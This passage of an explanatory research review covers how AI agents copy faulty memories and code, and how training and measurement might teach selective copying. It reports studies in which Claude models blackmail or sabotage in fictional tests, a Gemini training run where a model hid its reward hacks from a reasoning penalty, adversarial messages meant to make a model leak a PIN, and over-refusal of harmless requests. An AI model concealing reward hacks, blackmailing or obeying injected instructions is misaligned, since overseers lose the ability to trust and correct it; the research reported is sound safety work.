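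A fourth, artificial agent showed that small errors can spoil a memory. It had to predict a number from a hidden formula, and a prediction within 1.0 of the truth counted as a success. With a fixed memory, it succeeded 67.5% of the time. When the harness stored new predictions with errors of up to 1.6, the success rate fell to 63.2%. With a limit of 1.2, it was 67.4%, about the same as with the fixed memory. The growing memory did better than the fixed one only when the limit was 1.0, with a success rate of 71.0%.

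To isolate error propagation, Xiong and colleagues compared each memory with a version that retrieved the same tasks but held correct outputs. Agents that stored everything or used a weaker filter fell further behind this version as they worked. With the strict filter, the driving agent eventually outperformed it. Ida suggests this may be because the "correct" output was one human driver's path, which was not necessarily the best.

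The agents ran mainly on GPT-4o-mini, with further tests on models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A current model would presumably make fewer errors and judge its own work better. But the experiments on surrounding code suggest that current models still copy faults, so the loop is probably slower in newer agents but still present.

### How a wrong record takes over a task

In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) studied how single records affect an agent during a task, rather than how a memory grows. Their agents worked on simulated websites and received short pieces of advice in the form of a memory. Some advice was helpful, and some was plausible but wrong for the task. The wrong advice named real buttons on the page, so an agent that followed it took a valid step in the wrong direction. Each agent also did every task from the same starting point without a memory.

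The researchers divide the influence of a memory into three stages:

- **Entry:** the memory changes the first action it could affect.
- **Propagation:** the change carries over into later actions.
- **Recovery:** the agent gets back to a correct path, or fails to.

They then measure two things. The compliance rate is the share of runs in which the agent's first action follows the wrong advice, as judged by a language model. Damage per compliance is the average loss among those runs:

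damage per compliance = (1/|*C*|) × Σ (*y*ᵢ⁰ − *y*ᵢᶜ)

Here *C* is the set of tasks on which the agent complied. For each task *i* in that set, *y*ᵢ⁰ is 1 if the agent succeeded without a memory and 0 if it failed, and *y*ᵢᶜ is the same for the run with the wrong memory. If an agent complied on 50 tasks and solved 25 of them without the memory but only 12 with it, the damage is 13/50, or 26 percentage points. Comparing the two runs on the same tasks matters because an agent might comply mostly on tasks it finds hard anyway.

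The table shows results on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, when the wrong memory stayed in the context throughout. The success rates cover only the tasks where the agent complied.

| Model | Compliance rate | Success without memory | Success with wrong memory | Damage in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63% | 23.4% | 21.3% | 2.1 (−10.6 to 14.9) |
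| Gemma-4-26B | 63% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 7.1 (−4.8 to 19.1) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 26.4% | 17.0% | 9.4 (−3.8 to 22.6) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 18.5 (3.7 to 33.3) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66% | 49.0% | 23.5% | 25.5 (11.8 to 39.2) |

The models complied at similar rates, and the two that did best without a memory lost the most. For the other three, the interval includes zero, so these runs don't establish that complying hurt them. The order of the models is also uncertain, since even the intervals for the largest and smallest losses overlap. The researchers picked the 77 tasks because memory changed the outcome for at least one of the two Qwen models, which may inflate the losses.

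They therefore built MemTrapBench, 231 longer browser tasks whose traps they set before testing any model. Damage ranged from 10.2 to 28.6 points on the four models they report, and every interval excluded zero, which is strong evidence that the harm is real. This measure differs slightly from the earlier one because it covers all runs in which the first action changed, whether or not the agent followed the advice.

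As Chen and colleagues conclude, a wrong memory does more absolute damage to stronger agents, but mainly because they have more successes to lose. Across all the MemTrapBench tasks, it cut Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 22.5% to 1.3% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 10.8% to 1.3%, so both lost nearly all their successes. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the four without a memory, fell from 32.9% to 6.9% and kept the largest share of its successes. More capable models are still poorly protected against a wrong record, but these results give little reason to think they are easier to mislead.

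Most of the harm from a wrong memory occurs when the agent first follows it. In one group of MemTrapBench tasks, the page showed a prominent wrong option beside the right one. The three open-weight models solved between 24% and 36% of these tasks without a memory, but failed all of them when a memory recommended the wrong option. In WebArena runs where a wrong memory diverted the two Qwen models, they returned to the path they took without it only 7% to 15% of the time.

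Moving the memory from the system prompt to the bottom of each web page changed the damage by at most half a point in the three open-weight models. In OpenAI's ranking of sources, text on a web page has no authority by default, but these models followed the memory just as readily there as in the system prompt.

A general warning to verify before acting had a drawback, as did the warning about existing code in the study by Sun and colleagues. For Qwen3.5-27B, the general warning reduced the damage from wrong memories by 17.2 points, but it also reduced the gain from helpful ones by 11.0 points. On those figures, it helps overall only if more than 39% of the memories are wrong, and a set of memories with that many errors is probably not worth keeping.

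Letting the agent try first without a memory, and supplying a helpful one only after a failure, worked better than supplying one from the start. On WebArena, Qwen3.5-27B solved 40.3% of the tasks with no memory, 41.6% when it always had a helpful one, and 50.6% with this method. Retrying without a memory added only 2 or 3 points. The method requires a reliable sign that the first attempt failed and a first attempt that can be undone, so it wouldn't work for a task like emailing 1,800 library members.

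### Whether memory helps programming agents

A well-chosen record nearly doubled an agent's success in the simulated apps that Gupta and colleagues used. In *From Knowledge to Noise*, Lindenbauer, Groh and Schütze (2025) tried to get a similar gain in software projects, where an agent could learn its way around the code, but failed. They gave an existing bug-fixing agent, AutoCodeRover, a memory built from 236 successful runs and called the result CTIM-Rover. One part of the memory was a list of lessons that OpenAI's o1 had drawn from the runs, some general and some about a particular project. The other was the record of the most similar earlier task, which the harness supplied only when the match was close enough.

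Without a memory, the agent solved 42% of the 45 test tasks. The full CTIM-Rover solved 40%, as did a version with only the similar record, while a version with only the lessons solved 31%. The difference between 42% and 40% is one task, and the difference between 42% and 31% is five. The results therefore show no sign that the memory helped and are moderate evidence that the lessons did harm.

Two cases suggest how. In one, the bug was in the function `to_python`, but the agent investigated another function, `clean`. One of the stored lessons happened to advise keeping a web address "clean". When the researchers deleted that lesson and ran the task again, the agent fixed the bug. In the other case, the task description mentioned a constant, `FIXTURE_DIRS`, but the agent didn't search for it. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspected that the lessons, which mentioned no constants, had drawn it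 towards lower-case names. When they added the upper-case line "GRANDMA LIKES PASTA" to the memory, the agent solved the task.

A single rerun is weak evidence because agents vary from one run to the next. But both cases are consistent with how the induction heads described earlier behave, responding to repeated tokens regardless of meaning. The agent ran on GPT-4o and received all the lessons at once, relevant or not, so the failure may be due more to this design than to memory in general.

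Newer evidence supports that reading. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, stored the same past runs in two forms, as a cleaned-up account of the steps (workflow memory) or as a skill, a short document on what to do, what to check and what to avoid. They used GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three sets of practical computer tasks, and changed how many of the five source runs had succeeded. These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2, where it solved 59% of the tasks without any memory:

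| Source runs | Workflow memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Five successes | 45% | 75% |
| Three successes, two failures | 42% | 78% |
| Five failures | 28% | 52% |

Workflow memory did worse on this task set than on the other two, and it beat having no memory in some of the others. Averaged over all matched comparisons, skills did about 6 points better than workflow memory. Whether the runs had succeeded or failed mattered more consistently than the form of the memory. In all six combinations of model and task set, skills made from five successes beat having no memory, and skills made from five failures did worse than having none. The test tasks matched the ones that had produced the runs, so the gains may be smaller on less similar work.

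Skills appear to help because they leave out the failed attempts that an account of a run includes. Jiang and colleagues found that these attempts could distract the agent or use up its time. In about two-thirds of the skill runs they classified, the skill mainly kept the agent to a reliable sequence of steps and checks, while in under 5% it mainly supplied a missing fact.

### Storing only checked work

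An agent, or the harness that manages its memory, should store a piece of work as an example only after confirming that the work succeeded. The agent's own statement that it finished is not enough. A programming agent can run tests that cover the relevant behaviour, and the mailing agent can check the provider's log.

The check on what gets stored should be as different from the agent as possible. Ida notes that agents imitated their records more closely when a language model chose what to store, and suggests a loop in which the filter passes work in a style that models tend to rate highly, the agent imitates it, and the filter passes the imitation. Where only a model can judge the work, the results of Xiong and colleagues support training that model on a few hundred judged cases, although someone has to produce those cases for each kind of work.

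A designer can ask for independent support before turning one success into general advice. *Hierarchical Skill Evolution for Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that removes project-specific names from a procedure and promotes it to a shared library only after verifying that several projects support it. Checking several projects helps because ten successes in one project might all come from copying the first.

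Failed runs can be worth keeping as warnings, with the failure clearly marked. They are poor examples to copy, as the skills distilled from five failures showed.

### Keeping the outcome and the conditions

The old mailing record gave a limit, a duration and a start time. A better version would be:

> **Task:** email 1,200 overdue reminders by 9:00.
> **Method:** divide the number of messages by the provider's limit to get the sending time, then start that long before the deadline.
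> **Conditions:** limit of 100 a minute, one message per reminder, no other mail going out.
> **Outcome:** sending started at 8:48, and the provider's log shows all 1,200 accepted by 9:00.
> **Later uses:** none yet.

Because the record states its conditions, the next agent doesn't have to guess what the calculation assumed. If the limit is now 60 a minute, the agent can see the mismatch before calculating anything. The outcome line includes its evidence, so a reader can tell whether success was checked or only hoped for. That evidence is incomplete, though, because a provider can accept a message that never reaches the member.

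An agent should re-test an executable stored procedure before relying on it, at least when something the procedure depends on has changed. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, most skill libraries don't re-test a stored procedure before calling it.

### Reconsidering at the first changed step

Wrong records do most of their damage when they enter the context, and agents seldom recover, so the best time to question a record is just before it first changes what the agent does. The agent writes down the next action it would take based only on the task and the current state, ideally before it sees the record. If following the record would lead to a different action, the agent looks for a fact in the present task that explains the difference.

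In the mailing example, the agent can see that its start time of 8:00 differs from the record's 8:48 because conditions have changed, so it can keep 8:00. In another case, the record might be right. For example, the agent might plan to start at 8:00 when the record includes a note that the provider shuts down for maintenance until 8:15, which the agent can confirm on the provider's status page.

This adds one step per task, and the agent questions a record only where the record makes a difference, whereas the verification warning makes it suspicious of every record. Chen and colleagues did not test this method, so the case for it rests on where they found the damage. It also works poorly when the agent has no useful idea of its own. In one group of MemTrapBench tasks, the memory contained a value that the agent needed and could hardly get any other way, and the helpful version of the memory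 raised success by 58 to 74 points. An agent in that position should try the record's suggestion, starting with a step it can undo.

### Deleting records that keep failing

A filter will let some bad records through, and good ones go out of date. Later tasks reveal many of them, because each result is evidence about the records the agent used. Xiong and colleagues call these results "free quality labels", though an agent needs an existing way to judge its tasks to get them without extra work. Their rule deletes a record once the agent has used it more than a set number of times and its average result is at or below a threshold.

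With the strict filter, this rule raised the health-records agent's score from 38.7% to 42.1% and the device-attack agent's from 85.4% to 89.6%. It made little difference to the driving agent and slightly lowered the artificial agent's score. A second rule, which removed records that the agent rarely retrieved, shrank the memory without improving results. Together, the two rules cut the memory by up to 80% with roughly the same performance. Deletion can lower performance when the judge is weak, because the judge also throws out good records.

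The minimum number of uses keeps a record from being judged on a few unlucky failures. If an agent solves 40% of its tasks, there is an 8% chance that five tasks in a row will fail with a harmless record (0.6⁵). A fairer test compares the record's results with results on similar tasks where the agent didn't use it. That comparison also reveals problems in the memory as a whole. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the effect of a library isn't the sum of the effects of its individual skills. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a library with a net gain can still cause failures on tasks that succeed without it. A team can find these failures by running some tasks with the memory switched off.

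Cui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Closing the Feedback Loop* that an agent that keeps outdated lessons applies them wrongly, while one that deletes them no longer has what worked when the old conditions return. Recording the conditions under which each method worked helps with this problem. If the mailing record fails because the limit fell to 60, the agent should correct the conditions or set the record aside until the limit rises again. If it fails while its stated conditions still hold, the method is probably wrong, and the agent should delete the record and any later ones copied from it.

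## Training a model to copy selectively

Checks, filters and well-kept records work around a model's tendency to copy, but a developer who can train the model could change that tendency. An agent uses the same ability when it copies code that lacks a length check and when it picks up a project's field names from two open files, so training against imitation in general would weaken useful copying along with harmful copying. The training has to reward the model for telling good examples from bad ones, and whether it does depends largely on which examples the training tasks contain.

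### Why the training tasks need good and bad examples

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose every training task comes with one worked example. Copying a sound example earns one point, and copying a faulty one earns nothing. A model that ignores the example and works afresh succeeds 60% of the time. If *q* is the share of sound examples, the average scores are:

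- Always copying: *q*
- Never copying: 0.6
- Copying only the sound examples: *q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.6

The last of these assumes perfect judgement. The final column of the table uses a check like the one in the earlier calculations, which catches 70% of faults and rejects 5% of sound examples. The column also deducts 0.02 points for the time the check takes.

| Share of sound examples | Always copy | Never copy | Perfect judgement | Imperfect check |
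|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Training rewards a model for judging each example only when some examples are sound and others are faulty. With the imperfect check, between 36% and 91% of them have to be sound. A developer who trains only on tidy projects teaches the model to copy every example, since all of them are sound, while training only on sabotaged projects teaches it to ignore them.

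A mixture of sound and faulty examples doesn't help if the model has no way to tell them apart. It would then learn one policy for all of them, which here means copying whenever more than 60% are sound. A misleading clue is worse than no clue. If every faulty file in the training data is in a folder called `old`, the model can get a perfect score by never copying from that folder, without reading the code.

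`read_author` needs the argument order from `read_title` and a length check that `read_title` lacks, whereas the calculation treats an example as something to copy whole or not at all. A grader can require both the argument order and the check. But if the example's conventions are right and its method is wrong in every training task, the model can again succeed with a fixed rule of copying the conventions and never the method. Some tasks therefore need an example whose method is worth copying.

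Training also does not always reach the highest-scoring policy. If a model copies the fault in every attempt at a task, all the attempts get the same score, and there is no better attempt to reinforce. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements might show whether a drop in copied faults comes from the reward for safe code or from the model copying less in general.

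### Training models to rank their instructions

Nobody seems to have published a method for training models specifically to copy selectively. In the closest large body of work, researchers train models to rank instructions by source, in line with OpenAI's Model Spec, and test them on conflicting instructions rather than worked examples. This work began in 2024 with *The Instruction Hierarchy*, in which Wallace and colleagues trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with the higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflict.

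*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning to the same problem, using OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini. Each training task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a short program can check whether the model followed it. A second model writes a low-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, tries it out, and revises it based on the result. It always attacks the latest version of GPT-5-Mini, so its messages get harder to resist as training goes on. Averaged over 16 tests, the rate at which GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

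A model trained only on such attacks could score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden. In one, the instructions include a password and state that it isn't confidential, and refusing counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the average robustness score rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

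This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the argument for mixed examples, and the result supports it because the model learned a cruder rule without the harmless look-alikes. Even with them, training made GPT-5-Mini slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

However, ranking instructions would not have prevented the fault in `read_author`. As Guo and colleagues define it, the model follows the highest-ranked source first, then each lower one as long as it is compatible with everything above it. Suppose `read_title` counts as a very low-ranked request to "write it like this". The developer asked only for a function that copies the author's name. Leaving out the length check doesn't contradict that request, so a model that applied the ranking perfectly could still leave it out.

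The training would help if the developer had written that new code must handle messages of any length, because the example would then conflict with an instruction. Guo and colleagues saw something similar with safety rules. With a safety policy in the system prompt, the trained model's rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% for the original model.

A newer method could be easier to adapt to examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its training pairs from two text-processing instructions, each with a small Python program that carries it out. The programs generate the preferred and rejected responses, so nobody has to write them. For conventions, one program could follow a team's written rule and the other the old code. The paper also mentions FocalLoRA, which adjusts only the attention heads that respond to conflicts between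 instructions. A similar method might target the heads that Halawi and colleagues found copying labels from false demonstrations, though it would have to leave useful copying intact.

### Training models to use context more, or less

Symbol tuning is one of the few methods that its developers tested on demonstrations. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts that replaced the natural labels with arbitrary symbols such as "foo" and "bar". The prompts also left out any instructions explaining the task, so the models had to learn it from the examples. After this training, the models did better on new tasks taught by example and were much better at following examples whose labels had been flipped.

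In those training prompts the examples defined the task, so following them was always right. Symbol tuning therefore belongs in the top row of the table above. It should help an agent adopt an unusual but deliberate convention, such as storing prices in cents. But it doesn't train the model to reject examples. A model that follows flipped labels more readily may well also follow a faulty function more readily.

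Other researchers have trained models to resist unhelpful context, mostly in question answering. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned a model on a mixture, in this case questions accompanied by retrieved passages, some relevant and some not. Encouragingly, a thousand training examples were enough to make the model robust to irrelevant passages while still benefiting from relevant ones.

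However, an irrelevant passage is much easier to recognise than a faulty example. A passage about the wrong film shares little with the question, but `read_title` is highly relevant to `read_author` and is faulty only because it lacks one line.

### Projects with faulty neighbours

The most direct approach would be to train agents on the problem itself. Sun and colleagues recommend that training include "a substantial share of coding tasks with vulnerable existing code", and that models learn to prioritize secure implementation. They have not tested the idea and don't specify a training method.

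Reinforcement learning would suit training a model to copy selectively, because the experiment supplies paired projects and attacks that can be used to score programs automatically. The agents wrote some safe completions even when working next to unsafe code, so repeated attempts at some of the tasks should produce both safe and unsafe completions for the training procedure to compare.

The recommendation covers only vulnerable code. The reward calculation implies that training would also need plenty of safe neighbours, or the model would learn to ignore all neighbours and lose the benefit of safe ones. Sun and colleagues also found that the harm grows with the amount of unsafe code, so the tasks should vary how many neighbours share a fault. In some tasks, faulty functions should outnumber sound ones so that the model doesn't learn to copy the majority.

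A successful attack proves that the program has a vulnerability, but a program can withstand every attack the grader tries and still have one. Over thousands of attempts, a model could learn to defend only against the grader's particular inputs. One remedy is to borrow the attacker from Guo and colleagues, so that a second model keeps writing new inputs and a fixed program decides whether each one did damage.

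### Teaching reasons as well as cases

A model can't practise on every kind of fault, so much depends on whether the lesson carries over to faults it hasn't met. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this for a different norm. Their tests put Claude models in fictional situations where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help the model reach its goal. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took such an option after different kinds of extra training:

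| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the model behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it behaves well and discusses its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

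For the training data with reasoning, the researchers added a few sentences about openness, honesty or respect for rules to the prompt, collected the model's responses, and removed the sentences before training. The model behaved well in both sets of data. Training on the set without reasoning barely helped, even though every case in it closely resembled the tests.

The advice data resembled the tests much less, because the user has the dilemma and the model only comments on it, without using tools. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through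 later reinforcement learning.

These results favour teaching reasons, but the answers with reasons were also better answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. To prepare the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution more closely. Without that step the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so discussing a dilemma is evidently not enough if the discussion is mediocre.

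Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less optimistic seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found the same problem in models trained on cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on situations like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Kutasov and colleagues' more hopeful results come mainly from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, with a limited set of tests. A developer should therefore expect training on reasons to generalize better than training on cases, but should not count on either to generalize far.

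For copying, the equivalent of the advice data would be conversations in which a developer asks whether a new function should follow ten old ones that lack a length check. A good answer would explain that following the old naming style makes the code easier to read, but leaving out the check again gives an attacker another way in. Such conversations may help less here than they did for ethical dilemmas, because agents can already find most of these faults when asked but don't habitually look for them while they work. Kutasov and colleagues think that principles and demonstrations work best together, and an agent probably needs the demonstrations to practice noticing a missing line.

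### Scoring the work and not the commentary

Developers who train a model on explanations may be tempted to reward it for saying the right things about copying, which can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

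According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If hacks themselves also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

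In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the other run, although the evidence comes from one small run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

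Penalizing the model for writing "follow the pattern in `read_title`" would very likely teach it to stop writing the sentence, but it might still copy the function, and the developer would lose the clue to where the fault came from. Rewarding it for writing "I checked the example for missing safeguards" would teach it to write the sentence more reliably than to do the check. The grader should instead test the finished program with a 500-byte message and not score the reasoning.

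The final message to the user is harder, because the agent should tell the user about faults and training has to reward it for doing so. This is safe only when the grader can check whether the fault is real. Whoever builds the training task knows whether `read_title` has a vulnerability and can give the grader that answer. The grader can then reward a warning that names a real fault and penalise one that names an imaginary fault. It should give no reward for a general remark that the code may contain vulnerabilities.

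### A training set for selective copying

A training set for this behaviour could consist of families of tasks, each with one request and several versions of the project. In the library's C program, the request is always to complete `read_author`, and the surrounding code varies:

| What happens to a title that is too long | What `read_author` must do | Correct warning |
|---|---|---|
| `read_title` rejects it | Reject a name that is too long | None |
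| `read_title` cuts it to 64 bytes | Cut a long name to 64 bytes | None |
| `read_title` copies all of it, and nothing else limits the length | Stay within its 64 bytes | `read_title` has no length check |
| The calling code rejects it before `read_title` runs | Work for every message that gets through | None |

The labels are tests that a program can run. They include both ordinary and long messages. The rest of the program calls `read_author` with its arguments in the usual order and treats 0 as success, so an agent can't pass by ignoring `read_title`. An attempt earns one point if it passes every test, plus 0.2 points for a correct warning or minus 0.2 for a false one.

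Over the four versions, a model that copies everything and gives no warnings scores 3 points. A model that always adds the same `return -1` check also scores 3, because the check wrongly rejects long names in the second version. If it also gives a warning every time, it scores 2.6. The model has to read both `read_title` and the code that calls it to score the full 4.2.

Other families should keep the example the same and change the task. The approach used in the library's loans endpoint is right for a reservations endpoint that only librarians use but wrong for one that members use, so the model can't tell from the loans file alone whether to copy it. A third kind of family should include sound examples that look odd, such as prices in cents or identifiers sent as text because the phone app needs them that way. Without these, a model could learn to avoid copying anything unusual.

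Sound examples should probably outnumber faulty ones, since an agent that encounters a fault in half its training tasks may become too suspicious for ordinary work. With the figures used in the reward calculation, checking an example still raises the expected reward when 80% or even 90% of examples are sound. The share of sound examples should also vary between projects, so that the model has to judge how careful each project's authors were instead of learning one average. Guo and colleagues mixed in a small set of unrelated tasks, such as tool use and writing, to protect the model's general abilities, and the same precaution makes sense here.

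If the model almost never adds a missing check, reinforcement learning has few successful attempts to reinforce at first. The developer can start by preparing data as Kutasov and colleagues did. The model attempts the tasks with a security reminder in its prompt, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model on them with the reminder removed. In the study by Sun and colleagues, such a reminder made agents' code safer even alongside unsafe examples, so it should produce more good attempts for training.

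The developer should hold back whole kinds of cases, because a new function with the same missing check would show only that the model remembers the lesson. The training set might cover length checks and stored passwords in two programming languages. The held-out cases could then include:

- access rights, as a kind of fault the model has never practised on
- a third programming language
- snippets from web pages and records of earlier runs, if all the training examples came from project files
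- a quarterly report whose old formula no longer fits, as a test outside programming
- sound but unusual conventions, which a model that has merely become suspicious would refuse to copy

To find out whether reasons help, the developer could train one model on the coding tasks alone and another on the same tasks plus the advice conversations, with equal total training, and compare the two on these held-out cases. The cases should never enter the training data, even if the model does badly on them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like their tests improved the test results but not the results of separate audits, which made the remaining problem harder to see.

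## Measuring whether an agent copies well

After retraining a model or adding a warning to its prompt, a developer needs to know whether the agent now judges examples better or merely copies less. The developer can test this by running the same task many times and changing only the example.

### Changing only the example

For `read_author`, a tester would prepare three copies of the library's C program: one where `read_title` has a length check, one where it lacks the check, and one with no `read_title`. The request, the tools and the tests stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the example or from chance.

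Sun and colleagues built their web tasks this way. For each kind of vulnerability, they wrote a small patch that closes the hole, so removing one patch from a sound application leaves one known fault. They ran every test and attack on every version before any agent saw it. This step is necessary because one fault can hide another. In one application, the test for poorly protected passwords found nothing while a missing access check was already exposing the same data.

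Removing an example also shortens the context, which can itself change the results. To account for this, Chen and colleagues matched their helpful and wrong memories in length and added a control, a memory from an unrelated task on the same website. The control changed success by at most 3 points, so extra text alone had little effect.

Some tasks have no sensible version without an example. In the C and C++ programs of Sun and colleagues, for instance, the new code depends on the code around it. For such tasks, a tester can measure only the combined effect of the example's help and harm.

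### Scoring function and choice separately

A test that checks only whether the program works will miss most copying. When Zhu and colleagues compared written rules with code examples, 238 of 240 runs passed the hidden tests. In those same runs, the share that used the requested option ranged from none to all, depending on what the agent had been given. They saw this only because a second program checked which option each solution used. That program labeled solutions that used both options or neither as unclassifiable.

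*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* gives an example from Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates. An agent's change passed all 171 functional checks but left out the changelog entry that the project requires. Across 121 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed every functional test in 59.5%, but it both passed every test and met every applicable project norm in only 3.3%.

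A combined score can also suggest copying where there was none. In the web tasks, Sun and colleagues counted a run that took over 20 minutes as a failure, so an agent could score worse just by spending too long reading its neighbours. Their separate counts of each kind of vulnerability are better evidence of copying, because they rose mainly for the kinds that the neighbours contained.

Success also doesn't show where a good solution came from. An agent that adds a length check may have copied it from `read_title` or may always add one. The version of the task without an example shows how often the agent adds the check unaided.

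### Benefit, harm and the gap between them

Two measures describe what the agent copies:

- uptake of sound examples, the share of runs with a sound example in which the new work reproduces the part under test
- uptake of faulty examples, the share of runs with a faulty example in which the new work reproduces the fault

Three more describe what the copying does to the results:

- benefit = success with a sound example − success with no example
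- harm = success with no example − success with a faulty example
- gap = success with a sound example − success with a faulty example = benefit + harm

The gap is the easiest measure to report because it needs no baseline, but a small gap is not necessarily good. An agent that ignores every example has a gap of zero, but it also fails to pick up the project's field names. An agent that copies every sound example and no faulty ones still has a gap, which comes entirely from the benefit of copying the sound examples.

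The web results of Sun and colleagues show how much the gap can hide. The figures marked "about" follow from their published averages and gaps:

| Agent | Benefit (points) | Harm (points) | Gap (points) | Share of sound projects at which neighbours start to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0 | about 3.5 | 12.5 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 2.8 | 2.1 | about 4.9 | 43% |
| GLM 5.3 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 76% |

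GPT-5.6 Sol has the largest gap between its results with good and bad neighbours, but most of that gap comes from the benefit of good ones. GLM 5.3's gap is less than half as large, but it loses three times as much from bad neighbours as it gains from good ones.

The last column, the harm divided by the gap, is the break-even share of projects with sound neighbours. If a share *q* of projects have sound neighbours and the rest have faulty ones, neighbours help on average when *q* × benefit exceeds (1 − *q*) × harm. GPT-5.6 Sol benefits on average if more than 28% of projects have sound neighbours, while GLM 5.3 needs more than 76%. Few teams know this share for their own code, but many could guess whether it is above or below 28% or 76%.

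### Separating judgement from willingness to copy

Benefit and harm both depend on how readily the agent copies anything. Signal detection theory offers a way to remove this effect. It describes an observer, such as a radar operator, who has to decide whether a faint mark is an aircraft. One operator may report more aircraft than another because they see better, or only because they are more willing to raise the alarm.

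For copying, let *H* be the uptake of sound examples and *F* the uptake of faulty ones. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 30% becomes −0.52. The first measure, *d*′ (pronounced "d prime"), is zero for an agent that copies faulty examples as often as sound ones, and grows as the agent gets better at telling them apart. The second, the criterion *c*, is positive for an agent reluctant to copy and negative for one that copies readily.

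*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to a similar decision, whether a model should use a tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, often wrongly.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the same point about copying. Suppose copying a sound example always succeeds, copying a faulty one always fails, and working without copying succeeds half the time.

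| | Copies sound examples | Copies faulty examples | Benefit | Harm | Gap | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 30% | 45 | 15 | 60 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| Agent B | 65% | 55% | 32.5 | 27.5 | 60 | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Agent B after a warning | 40% | 30% | 20 | 15 | 35 | 0.27 | 0.39 |

Agents A and B have the same gap, but A is far better at telling the examples apart. On these assumptions the gap is the average of the two copying rates, so it measures willingness to copy, not judgement. The warning nearly halves B's gap by making B copy less of everything, but *d*′ hardly changes, so B is little better at telling the examples apart.

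The warning about existing code that Sun and colleagues tried may have worked the same way on web applications, but we can't tell because they report results and not copying rates. The choice of remedy depends on whether a model needs a different criterion or needs to get better at telling the cases apart. Dong and colleagues shifted a model's criterion by adjusting its internal activity, with no significant change in how well it told the cases apart. To improve that, they had to train the model on correct answers, which also moved the criterion.

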